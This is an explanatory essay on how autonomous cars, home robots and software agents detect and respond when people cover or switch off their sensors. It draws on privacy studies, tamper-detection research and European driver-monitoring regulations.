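# How an autonomous system should behave when users deliberately blind its sensors

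## Why do people cover or switch off a machine's sensors?

Autonomous systems carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They include self-driving cars, household robots and software agents that operate a computer for their user, and all of them depend on sensors. People sometimes cover or switch off those sensors on purpose. An older person might hang a towel over a care robot's camera before undressing, and someone whose AI agent sorts their email might turn off its activity log. A driver might tape over the camera that faces the driver's seat. In a truckers' forum thread, *How to deal with a driver facing camera?*, one driver writes that black tape "works wonders" and another suggests duct tape.

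All of these are cases of blinding, which means deliberately stopping a sensor from gathering data by covering it, switching it off or hiding what it is pointed at. Occlusion is the broader word for anything that blocks a sensor's view, whether deliberate or accidental. Deliberate and accidental blockages can look the same in a camera's image. Verizon Connect's *Driving behavior Driver camera covered*, a help page for vehicle fleet managers, lists a privacy cover, a build-up of grime and a sun visor as possible causes of a blocked view.

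### Sensors with two jobs

A monitoring sensor watches the people using the machine. The standard example is the driver-facing camera. According to *Cabin Camera*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, this camera can detect an inattentive driver and trigger an audible reminder to look at the road. An operating sensor is one the machine needs to do its task, such as a forward camera or a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Putting tape over the cabin camera removes the check on the driver without affecting the car's view of the road, but putting it over the forward camera takes away part of the car's ability to drive.

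Drivers who cover a camera to stop it recording them can also disable a safety function that depends on the same lens. The dashcam maker Surfsight offers a clip-on cover to assure drivers that the inside lens is not filming them, but Surfsight's *The in-cab lens cover* warns that the covered lens also stops working as a sensor.

The loss can be larger in a home. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes a robot that watches for falls and signals for help. It has a microphone, a lidar, three kinds of camera and a radio sensor that can detect breathing through a wall. The older person may want these off while visitors are in the house, but the robot needs them to do its job. If the person then falls, they may be unable to switch the robot back on. Even a robot that wakes up by itself may not find someone outside its range, and it may be unable to tell whether the person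 is lying in another room or has gone out. The paper suggests a "snooze" that limits how long the sensors can stay off, but someone who falls early in the snooze may still have to wait for it to end.

Designers can write software that lets a camera guide a robot without storing any pictures, but the person in front of the lens has to take that on trust. According to Tesla's manual, cabin images stay in the car by default. A driver can't confirm this by looking at the camera, but can see whether tape is covering it.

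Screen captures and activity logs serve as a software agent's sensors. An agent that uses screen captures to find buttons relies on them as an operating sensor, but they may also contain private messages or bank details. A log is closer to a monitoring sensor because it records what the user asked for and what the agent did. The agent may work well without a log, and people notice it is missing only when they need to find out something like why a file disappeared.

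### Who covers what, and with what

A built-in shutter or switch differs from an improvised cover in two ways. It can report its position to the machine electronically, and by fitting it the manufacturer has accepted that people will use it. Tape, towels and books offer neither. A designer who leaves out the shutter should still expect the tape, which makes it a case of foreseeable misuse: use the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. (The term sounds harsher than it is. Much foreseeable misuse is quite reasonable from the user's side.)

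We can expect people to cover a machine's sensors because they have done the same to laptops for years. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) describes users who block their webcams with tape, sticky notes or sliders because they have heard that attackers can suppress the indicator light and so don't trust it. They also often forget to put the cover back after a call. On a machine that relies on its camera for safety, it matters more if they forget to remove the cover once they no longer need privacy.

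Shalawadi, Getschmann and colleagues (2024), in *Manual, Hybrid, and Automatic Privacy Covers for Smart Home Cameras*, asked 90 smart home camera users to judge three prototype covers shown in videos. The manual cover was a slider, the hybrid cover closed by itself after use but had to be opened by hand, and the automatic cover used a motor to open and close. About a third of the participants preferred a camera with no cover, and that group reported the lowest privacy concerns. Across all participants' rankings, however, the automatic cover came first and the camera without a cover came last. One participant already puts a book in front of the lens when she wants privacy. Another worried that she would constantly forget to uncover a camera with a manual or hybrid cover. Because 71 of the 90 were the main users of their cameras, the survey reflects the views of people who chose to have a camera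 more than those of others who live with one.

Earlier research reviewed by Shalawadi and colleagues found that other household members and visitors also cover cameras, unplug them, jam them or ask the owner to turn them off. Owners are not always receptive to these requests. One said in the survey that guests who feel invaded "can leave or not visit", which leaves a guest who stays with few options besides covering the camera.

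The user of a machine may also have no say over its sensors. TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026) reports on a woman who found a camera in her rented Audi that was recording her and reminding her aloud to wear her seat belt. She had not known about the camera, and as a medical professional she held confidential conversations with patients while driving.

So the same towel may have been hung by the user, by a bystander such as a guest or a cleaner, or by an outsider such as a burglar, and their claims on the machine differ. A user can accept a risk on their own behalf. A guest has a fair claim not to be filmed but a weaker claim to switch off the fall detection their host depends on, and a burglar has no claim. There may also be a third party who is exposed to the machine's risks but did not choose to blind it, such as the pedestrian ahead of a car with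 a taped cabin camera, or the frail husband of the woman who hung up the towel.

### Five motives

Privacy is the obvious motive. *Privacy Sensitive Robotics* (2018) cites a division of privacy into four kinds: informational (over personal information), physical (over one's space), psychological (over thoughts and values) and social (over dealings with others). A lens cover protects mainly informational privacy, and a robot standing in the bedroom still intrudes on physical privacy when its lens is covered.

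A machine's sensors can make people uncomfortable even if nobody ever sees a picture. *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students’ psychological well-being* describes a robot that unsettled some of the students who used it by turning towards sudden noises and following people's faces. In response, its designers planned a hat that covers the cameras and puts the robot to "sleep". The hat is a sensible answer because it stops the robot from staring at people as well as from seeing them.

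Another reason is distrust of the operator, meaning the company or employer that controls the device and its data. A person may be content for a machine to see them but still doubt where the images go. *A Roomba photographed a woman on the toilet* (Pringle, 2023) reports that images of a woman who was helping to test a new robot vacuum ended up on social media. According to TechSpot, Tesla employees shared intimate videos from customers' cars. Even an honest operator may have to hand over footage. In IAPP's *Driver-monitoring footage raises privacy concerns* (2021), the privacy lawyer John Davisson points out that police or insurers can obtain recordings later. Hackers add to the worry. After a report that attackers could reach the cameras of some Ecovacs vacuums, a TechRadar writer imagined throwing a blanket over one in *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you*.

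Evasion means blinding a sensor to hide the conduct it is there to detect, as when a driver covers the cabin camera to use a phone. Sabotage means blinding it to harm the machine or the people who depend on it. Both matter a great deal for safety, but the machine may be unable to tell either from a wish for privacy. The two truckers who recommend tape don't say why. Verizon Connect supplies privacy covers with its dashcams, notes that drivers cover lenses for a variety of reasons, and advises managers to ask if in doubt. If a machine responds to every cover with a lockout, which denies a function for a set period after misuse, it deters the driver who wants to use a phone but also penalises the one who was changing a shirt.

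### How strong is the evidence for privacy?

The most direct test of what people do in front of a monitoring device is a 2012 study by Caine, Šabanović and Carter, *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*. It recruited 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community and brought them to a five-room research house at Indiana University. Each participant named someone who could act as their caregiver, then imagined that this person was monitoring them through a device. To give participants an innocent secret to keep, the study had them prepare a surprise birthday party for that caregiver. Participants phoned a guest, blew up a balloon, hung a banner and put on a "happy birthday" T-shirt.

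The researchers randomly assigned six people to each of three devices: a camera on the wall, a stationary robot with a webcam on top, and the same robot remotely controlled to follow the participant around the room. Four of the six people in front of the wall camera took some action to protect their privacy, compared with one of six with each robot. The researchers had expected the moving robot to prompt the most precautions, because it makes the watching obvious. Across the three groups, people covered the lens with a painting or adhesive tape, turned the robot's camera around, spoke evasively on the phone, moved the party into another room, and covered their chests to hide the T-shirt.

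The evidence for a difference between the devices is weaker than those percentages suggest. Caine and colleagues pooled the two robot groups, obtained a p-value of .057 and called the difference significant, although it misses the usual threshold of .05. That value also corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which is appropriate when a result contradicts the prediction, gives about .11 on the same counts. The devices' positions may also have mattered, because the camera hung near the ceiling with a wide view and the robots sat low. Some participants took no precautions because they assumed the caregiver was already on the way. The better supported finding is that six of the 18 participants hid from the device without prompting and for a harmless reason, so concealment is poor evidence of bad intent.

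A questionnaire in the same study asked how comfortable people would feel doing various things at home with the device present. Comfort fell most for sex with a partner, by about five points on average in the wall-camera group but only half a point in the mobile-robot group. Caine and colleagues suggest that people thought they could send the robot out of the room. If so, people have less reason to blind a machine that leaves when asked. Comfort rose for exercise and dancing, during which people might fall. The same person may want the sensor on for some activities and off for others, so covering the lens need not mean rejecting the robot.

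Distrust is clearer in a design study, *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invited 15 households, 36 people aged 3 to 67, to a laboratory furnished as a living room to meet Temi, a wheeled touchscreen robot that a researcher steered by remote control. The households marked on floor plans where they would let it go, worked through scenarios in which it might overhear or reveal something private, and proposed features to prevent that.

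Many participants did not believe that the big technology companies acted in their interests, and software settings did not reassure them. Almost every household asked for physical controls such as on/off buttons, lens covers and removable storage. Several compared the robot to smart speakers, which they did not trust to stop listening unless unplugged. Households also wanted a "privacy mode" in which the robot stops all recording and processing but continues its other functions. This is a reasonable request, but the maker can't fully meet it if the robot steers by its camera.

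Members of the same household also disagreed. When one mother said she could send the robot to check on her children, her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother predicted that the two of them would go back and forth. Li and colleagues recorded what a well-educated sample wanted after a single session, so their study is strong evidence that people will want a shutter but cannot show how often they would close it at home.

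Some people don't mind a machine's sensors. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, seven participants had no privacy worries, though they knew that the robot navigated by camera and that remote operators could connect to it. Two others objected to people looking in unannounced and proposed a log of remote access. Such attitudes can change with use. During the trial in *Piloting home telepresence to support social connectedness among older adults*, one participant who had reported no privacy concerns discovered that the camera's view included the bathroom.

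Whether people accept a sensor also depends on what it captures. In *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty*, fourteen older adults were uncomfortable with an ordinary camera at home, while the whole group was more positive about a depth camera that shows only a silhouette. Many of them objected more to the recognisable picture than to the monitoring.

### Four ways to respond

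Whatever the motive, the machine now lacks data it was built to use, and its designers can have it respond in four basic ways. Refusal means not starting a function, or ending it, because a required sensor is unavailable. A moving machine must first make a safe stop, which means reaching a stable, low-risk state before it ends its service. Graceful degradation means dropping only the functions that need the lost sensor. Alerting means telling the user or someone else that the sensor is blind, sometimes through escalation, a timed series of stronger warnings that ends in an intervention if nobody responds. Continuing means operating as before without the missing data and without telling anyone.

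## Can the machine tell that it has been blinded, and why?

A machine can refuse to operate, turn off some functions or alert someone only if its software detects that a sensor has stopped supplying useful data. If the software misses the blockage, the machine keeps operating. Software can detect many blockages, though less reliably than the best published accuracy figures suggest. Finding the cause takes more evidence, and sensor data seldom show why a person covered the lens.

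### Five signs of a blocked sensor

Most camera checks compare the current picture with the camera's normal view. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) describes the usual steps. The software measures a feature of each new image, such as the number of sharp edges, and makes the same measurement on reference images taken when the camera was working properly. It raises an alarm when the difference between the two, called the residual, passes a set threshold.

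Darkness is the simplest sign of a blinded camera, and detecting it needs no reference image. The software can raise an alarm when nearly all the pixels are black or when the sensor measures no light. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set the second test as the minimum for driver distraction warning systems. Checking for darkness catches a closed shutter or thick black tape, but it misses a sheet of white paper, which lets light through, and it gives a false alarm in an unlit garage.

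A second sign is loss of detail. An object pressed against a lens is out of focus, so the image turns smooth even if it stays bright. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions for Camera Tamper* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a detector based on this effect. It measures the average brightness of each frame and how much neighbouring pixels differ, then compares both with the average of the last 12 clean frames. It reports a cover when the difference between neighbours falls below 45% of its usual value and the brightness has shifted by between 20 and 45 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The limits on the brightness shift stop ordinary lighting changes from setting off the alarm, but they also made the detector miss two covers, which the researchers found when they reviewed footage that had raised no alarm.

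If a cover stays on for an hour and the software keeps updating its reference with recent frames, the covered view becomes the reference and the alarm stops. Ma and colleagues avoid this by adding only clean frames to the reference. In their test with a lasting cover, the alarm stayed on, whereas the alarm in a version that learned from every frame stopped. A machine that starts up with tape already on the lens has no clean frames for comparison, so the detector also checks at start-up for images that are very dark or very flat.

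The third sign is a frozen scene, because a camera feed can be sharp and bright but stuck on an old frame. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes an experiment in which a repeated still image of a stop sign replaced a car camera's live video. One detector compared successive frames and raised an alarm throughout, because the false frames were all identical. Another detected that the frames' timestamps did not match the time that had passed. A third checked only that the frames had the camera's usual settings, and missed the attack. All three checks could miss a photograph held in front of the lens, because the camera would still produce fresh timestamps and slightly different frames.

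Disagreement between sensors can expose blinding. If the wheel sensors detect motion but the forward camera's view never changes, one of them must be wrong. A seat sensor may also register a driver while the cabin camera shows no face. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that used radar as the trusted reference for finding faults in cameras and lidars. Radar works well in darkness and bad weather, but dirt on its housing weakens the signal, so the reference can fail too.

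Having several sensors can also hide a blockage. Possenti and colleagues point out that systems which combine sensor data may compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is. A car with tape over one camera might drive almost normally, and nobody would learn that it had lost its backup until a second sensor failed. The car needs to check each sensor separately as well as combine their data accurately.

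The fifth sign comes from a switch that reports whether the camera's shutter is open or closed. If the image is black and the shutter is reported closed, that explains the black image. If the shutter is reported open, the cause may be tape, darkness or a fault. A clear image when the shutter is reported closed means that the shutter or its switch has broken, which matters to anyone relying on it for privacy. Software agents can make the same comparison with logs. A log that stops while logging is still turned on needs an explanation, whereas one that stops after the user turns logging off is already explained by the setting.

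### How often detectors get it wrong

Ma and colleagues tested their detector on 400 short sequences made from eight background videos. They used software to add covers, lighting changes and other disturbances, with 80 sequences for each condition. The detector detected 93.8% of the covers. It gave false alarms on 3.8% of the undisturbed sequences and on 10% of those with a sudden lighting change. A simpler method, which compared the overall distribution of brightness values, detected every cover but also gave a false alarm for every lighting change.

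The detector did much worse on a public dataset of about 4.5 million frames from two other surveillance cameras. With its thresholds unchanged, it caught only 8 of 192 covering events and raised false alarms on 4 to 5% of normal frames. Most of the covers did not produce the combination of lost detail and shifted brightness that the detector requires. A neural network trained on one of the two cameras detected 89% of tampered frames from that camera, including blurred and moved views, with false alarms on about 5% of normal frames. On the other camera, no threshold let it detect any tampering without exceeding that false-alarm rate.

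The results for physical covers are similar. Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*, collected 3,600 outdoor photographs over ten days, 600 of them with the lens obstructed and others blurred or rotated. A set of simple rules using eight normal reference images classified 90.5% of the test images correctly, and a neural network reached 99.75%. The network needed 2,400 training images, half of them abnormal, and Attarha and colleagues warn that moving the camera would mean collecting a new set. This is a serious limitation for a household robot because its camera moves all day. When Ma and colleagues ran their cover test on these photographs, it detected 20 to 39% of the obstructed ones, with false alarms on less than 1% of normal images.

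Accuracy can also be misleading, because most images come from unobstructed cameras. Mantini and Shah compared ten image measurements on a day of surveillance video with simulated tampering. One measurement detected none of the covered images and still scored 89.8% accuracy by labelling everything normal. The best measurement for covers detected 37% of the covered images but scored lower, at 86.6%. They used one fixed threshold for each measurement to compare them, so a tuned system should do better.

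The length of a test also matters. Ma and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 9.09 hours of normal video, but that result is statistically compatible with nearly eight false alarms per camera per day. If each one made a robotaxi pull over, the service would be unusable.

A system with a partly blocked sensor must also judge how much blockage is too much. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained software to mark which parts of a car camera's image were clear, slightly obscured, heavily obscured or opaque. Their best system in the main comparison labelled 94% of pixels correctly on 497 test images. The location of the dirt matters because a small patch can hide the lane markings while leaving most of the picture clear. However, inconsistent human labels affected about 1,375 images, and the same scene might be marked slightly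 obscured in one image and heavily obscured in another, so a detector trained on them has no firm line between a dirty lens and a blocked one.

### Different causes with the same image

A black image is weak evidence that someone has taped over the camera. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists how each part of a vehicle camera can fail. A broken shutter can turn the picture black, and heat, water, ice or an electrical overload can leave the camera with no image. A driver's hand near the top of the steering wheel may also block a camera mounted behind it. These causes are easier to tell apart by what happens before and after the image disappears.

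| Cause | How it begins | How long it lasts | What a request to clear the lens achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape or towel | Suddenly | Until someone removes it | The view returns if the person is willing and able |
| Dirt | Usually gradually, but mud can splash | Until someone cleans the lens | The view returns after a wipe |
| Darkness | At dusk, in a tunnel or when a light goes off | Until the light returns | Nothing, unless someone turns on a light |
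| Camera fault | Suddenly or gradually | Permanently, or on and off | Nothing |
| Hand on the wheel | Suddenly | Usually seconds | The view returns when the hand moves |

The table describes typical cases, and no single column is enough to identify the cause. Tape and an electrical fault can both begin suddenly and last all day. Asking someone to clear the sensor is then the most useful test, because removing tape restores the sensor but clearing it won't fix an electrical fault.

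Waiting also helps, since a hand usually moves away within seconds. Mantini and Shah note that a large object passing a surveillance camera may block most of the view without counting as tampering. But a moving machine runs partly blind while it waits. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a delay that is harmless in a parked robot could be dangerous on a motorway.

The machine can run some tests by itself. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that change a camera's position, exposure or focus to get evidence missing from the current view. A home robot might switch on a lamp to check whether the room is just dark. If the image stays black, a cover or a fault becomes more likely.

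Software must detect the problem before it can ask anyone to fix it, and AI assistants have been poor at this. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 hours of first-person video, most of it recorded or shared by blind people. One task was to warn the user in time that something was obstructing the camera. No model scored above 28.9 out of 100 on this task, which was scored on both the timing and the correctness of the warning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. People, including blind users like these, can also cover a lens without knowing it, in which case a spoken request to uncover it solves the problem.

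If the cover stays on after a request to remove it, the software still can't determine whether the person refused. They may be asleep, have fallen, or not have heard the request, or the loudspeaker may be faulty.

### Inferring motive from a cover

A detector that correctly identifies tape over a camera should not draw conclusions about intent, because the image is the same whoever put the tape there. Ma and colleagues follow this rule, writing that their detector's output is "not evidence about people, behavior, or intent". Some researchers instead treat the cover itself as proof of bad intent. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016), for example, defines the obstruction of a camera as "a malicious action". A cover can change the odds of bad intent without proving it, and an invented example shows by how much.

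Suppose 100,000 people each take a robotaxi ride alone. Ten of them intend harm, and five of those ten cover the cabin camera. Of the other 99,990, 1% also cover it, for reasons such as privacy. About 1,005 passengers then cover the camera, and five of them intend harm. The chance that any given passenger intends harm is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. For a passenger who has covered the camera, the chance is 5 in 1,005, or about 0.5%.

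Covering the camera is therefore fairly strong evidence of harmful intent, making it about 50 times as likely. But harmful intent is so rare to begin with that 99.5% of the people who cover the camera are innocent. The factor of 50 is the ratio of the two covering rates, 50% and 1%. Multiplying the original odds of about 1 to 10,000 by 50 gives about 1 to 200.

The result depends heavily on the invented rates:

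| Change to the example | Harmful passengers who cover | Other passengers who cover | Share of coverers who intend harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| All ten harmful passengers cover | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10% of the others cover | 5 | 9,999 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% of the others cover | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 100 passengers intend harm | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 2,000 passengers intend harm | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |

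Suspicion can become reasonable if innocent covering is very rare, perhaps because the camera sits behind a panel that takes tools to open. With ten harmful passengers, most people who covered the camera would intend harm only if fewer than about one innocent passenger in 20,000 covered it. Suspicion can also become reasonable if the misconduct is common. Suppose that in 100,000 car journeys, 5,000 drivers plan to use a phone and 30% of them tape over the cabin camera first, while 1% of the other drivers also tape it. Of the 2,450 taped cameras, 1,500 belong to phone users, or 61%. A taped camera is therefore quite good evidence that a driver plans to use a phone, even though it is poor evidence of a planned assault.

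Nobody has measured these rates for robotaxis or home robots. In Caine and colleagues' birthday-party experiment, one in three participants hid from the device. If innocent passengers covered the camera that often, about 33,000 would do so, and the chance that someone who covered it intended harm would be 0.015%, only slightly higher than before the camera was covered.

Detection errors make an alarm even weaker evidence of intent to harm. Suppose the robotaxi's detector matched the rates that Ma and colleagues measured on short clips, so that it caught 93.8% of covers and gave false alarms on 3.8% of uncovered rides. It would raise about 4,700 alarms, of which only about 940 would come from covered cameras. Roughly one alarm in a thousand would involve a passenger who intended harm.

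Ten rides with the camera covered are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the passenger's motive, because someone who values privacy will probably cover it every time. Timing may be more informative. A driver who tapes over the camera just after an alert about looking away gives more reason for suspicion than one who does so before setting off, although the first driver may only be annoyed by the noise.

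### What an explanation adds

The machine could also ask why the camera is covered. This works best when the person had no particular reason for leaving it covered. Someone who forgot to open the shutter can open it, and someone who didn't know about the mud can wipe it off. An honest answer also helps the machine fit its response to the person's need. Someone changing a shirt needs a few minutes of privacy, while someone who never wants the bedroom filmed needs a permanent arrangement.

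The question is a weak test of intent because a dishonest person can give the same answer as an honest one. In the original example, suppose that 90% of the innocent passengers who covered a sensor answer "privacy", and that all five harmful passengers do too because it is the obvious excuse. Then 900 innocent people and 5 harmful ones give that answer, so the chance of harmful intent after hearing it is 5 in 905, or 0.55%, slightly higher than before the machine asked. An answer can separate the two groups only if they give it at different rates, and most of that difference disappears when lying is easy and carries no penalty.

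A user's explanation is more useful when it implies something the machine can check. If the user says the lens is dirty, wiping it should restore the picture. If they ask for ten minutes to change clothes, the cover should come off after about ten minutes. A cover left on longer doesn't prove bad intent, because people forget, but it gives the machine a reason to ask again. Even if the cover comes off on time, a dishonest user can have done the harm within those ten minutes.

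Asking why a sensor was covered can burden honest users too. Someone who covers a camera to hide a medical problem may have to choose between revealing it and lying. Accepting "I'd rather not say" spares them that choice, though the answer gives the machine no information about motive.

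## What must cars do when the driver-facing camera is covered?

Rules for cars mostly apply regardless of the driver's motive. In Europe, when someone covers the driver-facing camera, the car may carry on with a warning light showing if the driver is steering, but it must restrict or end its help if it is steering while the driver supervises.

### What driver assistance leaves to the driver

Many new cars can control their own speed and steering for long stretches. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, while lane centring steers to keep the car in its lane. Engineers class the combination as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the car. The driver may stop watching only at Level 3 and above, and at Level 3 only in the conditions the system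 was built for.

The main rules for Level 2 systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle regulations. The introduction to Regulation 171 says a car should watch its driver because drivers trust the assistance more and supervise it less as it gets better. People are also bad at monitoring anything for long periods, as the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, points out in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*.

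Cars check for supervision with steering wheel sensors that detect the driver's hands and a cabin camera that follows the driver's eyes and head. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can't directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering. A driver who covers the camera therefore removes useful but inconclusive evidence of attention.

### The distraction warning

Since July 2026, the EU has required a distraction warning system in every new car sold there, as Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*. The system estimates where the driver is looking and warns them if they look down for too long, for example at their lap or the centre console. It doesn't steer or brake the car.

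The detailed requirements are in Delegated Regulation 2023/2590. According to the annexes the European Commission sent to EU member states in July 2023, the system must switch itself on above 20 km/h. It must warn drivers after they have looked down for at most 6 seconds, or 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. Carmakers may add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions they have declared in advance. At 50 km/h a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds.

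The driver can turn the warnings off. The carmaker decides whether the switch silences only the warnings, which leaves the camera running, or stops the whole system. Either way, whatever the driver switched off comes back on the next time they start the car.

The annexes also allow the system to use a camera but not to identify the driver, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function. These limits address some of the privacy concerns that lead drivers to tape over the camera, though drivers still have to trust that the system follows them.

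If something covers the camera for more than a short time, the system must detect this and show a constant visual warning. The requirements do not call for the system to slow the car, stop it or prevent it from starting. The visual warning is optional for temporary problems. If the system can't see enough of the driver's face, perhaps because of a scarf, the carmaker may explain the limitation in writing instead of having the car show a message when it happens.

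This response is mild, but a harsher one would be hard to justify when the driver may lawfully switch the system off on every trip. The switch resets at each start, so the driver has to decide again whether to go without the warning. A driver who leaves tape on the lens never has to make that decision again, but a light stays on. Inspectors can also use that light to check the system at a roadworthiness test, so they may notice a permanent cover.

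The same approach is spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 183, which is based on the EU rules. All 35 parties present for the vote supported it.

### Assisted driving needs a working monitor

Regulation 171 is stricter because it covers cars that can steer for the driver. Assistance may become active only if the car can monitor whether the driver has disengaged from driving. Since the regulation requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes, tape over the only cabin camera should stop the assistance from starting, though the driver can still drive without it.

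If the camera is covered while the assistance is already running, and the car temporarily can't tell whether the driver is looking at the road, the assistance must not take the car out of its lane. In this form of graceful degradation, it can keep steering within the lane but can't overtake or move over for an exit.

A covered camera also shortens the time a driver may keep their hands off the wheel. Above 10 km/h, the car must normally display a request to put them back once they have been off for 5 seconds. It may wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, which it can't do with the camera covered.

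The provision on lost gaze detection does not define "temporarily". A separate provision requires the car to detect failures that affect safe operation, including blocked sensors, and to end the affected assistance safely. Tape left on the cabin camera would reasonably count as such a failure, since the car may not start the assistance without working monitoring. The regulation lets the manufacturer set when a temporary loss becomes a failure, in a safety plan that the approval authority assesses, so two approved cars could keep steering for different lengths of time after a driver covers the camera.

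UNECE also requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as covering the camera. They must give drivers free information on how the car detects disengagement and manages privacy. A driver who reads it may learn before the journey, rather than at motorway speed, that they will lose the assistance if they cover the lens.

### When the hands leave the wheel too

The original version of Regulation 171 assumes that the driver's hands stay on or near the wheel. An amended version, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025, lets cars suspend the hands-on request on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The car then relies mainly on the camera to check that the driver is paying attention. It must prompt a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h, or for 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Between those speeds the limit falls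 steadily, reaching about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h.

The amended text keeps the rule that the car must stay in its lane when it temporarily can't detect the driver's gaze. That rule gives less protection when the driver's hands are off the wheel. If the camera is covered while both hands are on the wheel, the steering wheel sensors still provide some evidence that someone is ready to take over. In hands-off driving, the car has almost no such evidence until the driver holds the wheel again.

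Under the amendment, a car that can foresee a limit requiring hands on the wheel must ask the driver to put them there at least 5 seconds before reaching it. If the limit is sudden, as when a jacket falls over the camera lens, the car must tell the driver to take over the steering immediately. A hands-on request is enough if the car will keep helping with the steering once the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Manufacturers must describe the conditions in which their cars may suspend the hands-on request. If a manufacturer lists a working cabin camera among those conditions, this procedure applies when the camera is covered.

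Another provision applies when the camera's view is clear but uninformative. The car must prompt the driver to look at the road if the driver's gaze, or head position where the car uses that instead, does not move for a significant time. The prompt could rouse a daydreaming driver who is staring ahead, and it might also expose a photograph of a face fixed in front of the lens.

The amendment also introduces a lockout of at least 30 minutes for drivers who don't pay enough attention. It applies once the car has had to begin its response to an unavailable driver. It also applies, at the latest, after two urgent alerts to take control for prolonged inattention, or three escalated attention requests within half an hour. Covering the camera doesn't by itself trigger the lockout, though a driver who briefly blocks the lens while pulling off a jumper may lose some assistance until the view returns.

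In June 2026, UNECE's members adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the amendments let a car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The car may do this with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, but only with them on the wheel on other roads, including city streets.

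ETSC objects that the main safeguard only checks that the driver is looking ahead, which doesn't show that they are ready to act. The objection is sound whether or not the camera is covered. But it also means that the new rules rely more on the camera, so what the car does when the camera can't see the driver matters more.

Some governments had doubts as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes the January 2026 meeting at which UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that the extensions brought assisted driving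 too close to automated driving. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation, which suggests that the working party had little.

### Ten seconds under Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets a time limit where Regulation 171 does not. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (July 2026 version) requires cars to prevent drivers from activating assisted driving while the monitoring system is completely blocked. If the monitoring system loses its view or fails during the drive, the assistance must end within 10 seconds and stay unavailable until monitoring works again.

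The protocol also closes a gap left by the EU's off switch. Drivers may turn monitoring off and go without distraction warnings while driving manually, but activating the assistance must turn monitoring back on so that the car doesn't steer unsupervised.

Carmakers can legally ignore these conditions, which are only requirements for earning points in Euro NCAP's ratings. A car that fails them can score at most 5 of the 25 points for driver monitoring. Euro NCAP requires at least half of the 25 before a car can earn any driver monitoring points in its main safety rating, which awards the stars and is the rating buyers are most likely to see. A manufacturer that lets its car steer while the camera is covered therefore gets no driver monitoring points in that rating.

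The 10-second limit applies to complete blockage. A strip of tape across half the lens may leave enough of the face visible for the software to keep working, or may only make it less accurate. The limit also does not specify what the car should do during the 10 seconds.

### Why one cover brings different responses

Suppose a driver on a motorway hangs a cloth over the cabin camera while driver assistance is on. In a car built to meet all three sets of rules, the assistance first stops making lane changes. Within 10 seconds it switches off, and the driver has to steer. The EU rules let the distraction warning pause while an assistance system with its own monitoring is running, so the warning may have been off until now. It must now come back on, but if it uses the same camera, it can't monitor the driver either. If the cloth stays up, a warning light comes on, and the driver can continue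 for another 300 kilometres.

| Rules | Force | Camera already covered | Camera covered during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, distraction warning | Law for new cars | The car drives normally with a constant warning light | The same, once the cover has lasted |
| UNECE, assisted driving | Condition of approval | The assistance can't start without working monitoring | The car stays in its lane during a temporary loss, and the assistance ends safely after a failure |
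| Euro NCAP, assisted driving | Condition for points | The assistance can't start | The assistance ends within 10 seconds |

Losing distraction warnings leaves a driver with the same job and controls as someone driving an older car that never had them. Assisted driving, however, depends on a person who supervises and steps in when the system fails, and the camera checks that someone is doing so. If nobody is supervising, the car is steering itself with a system that its makers did not design to drive alone.

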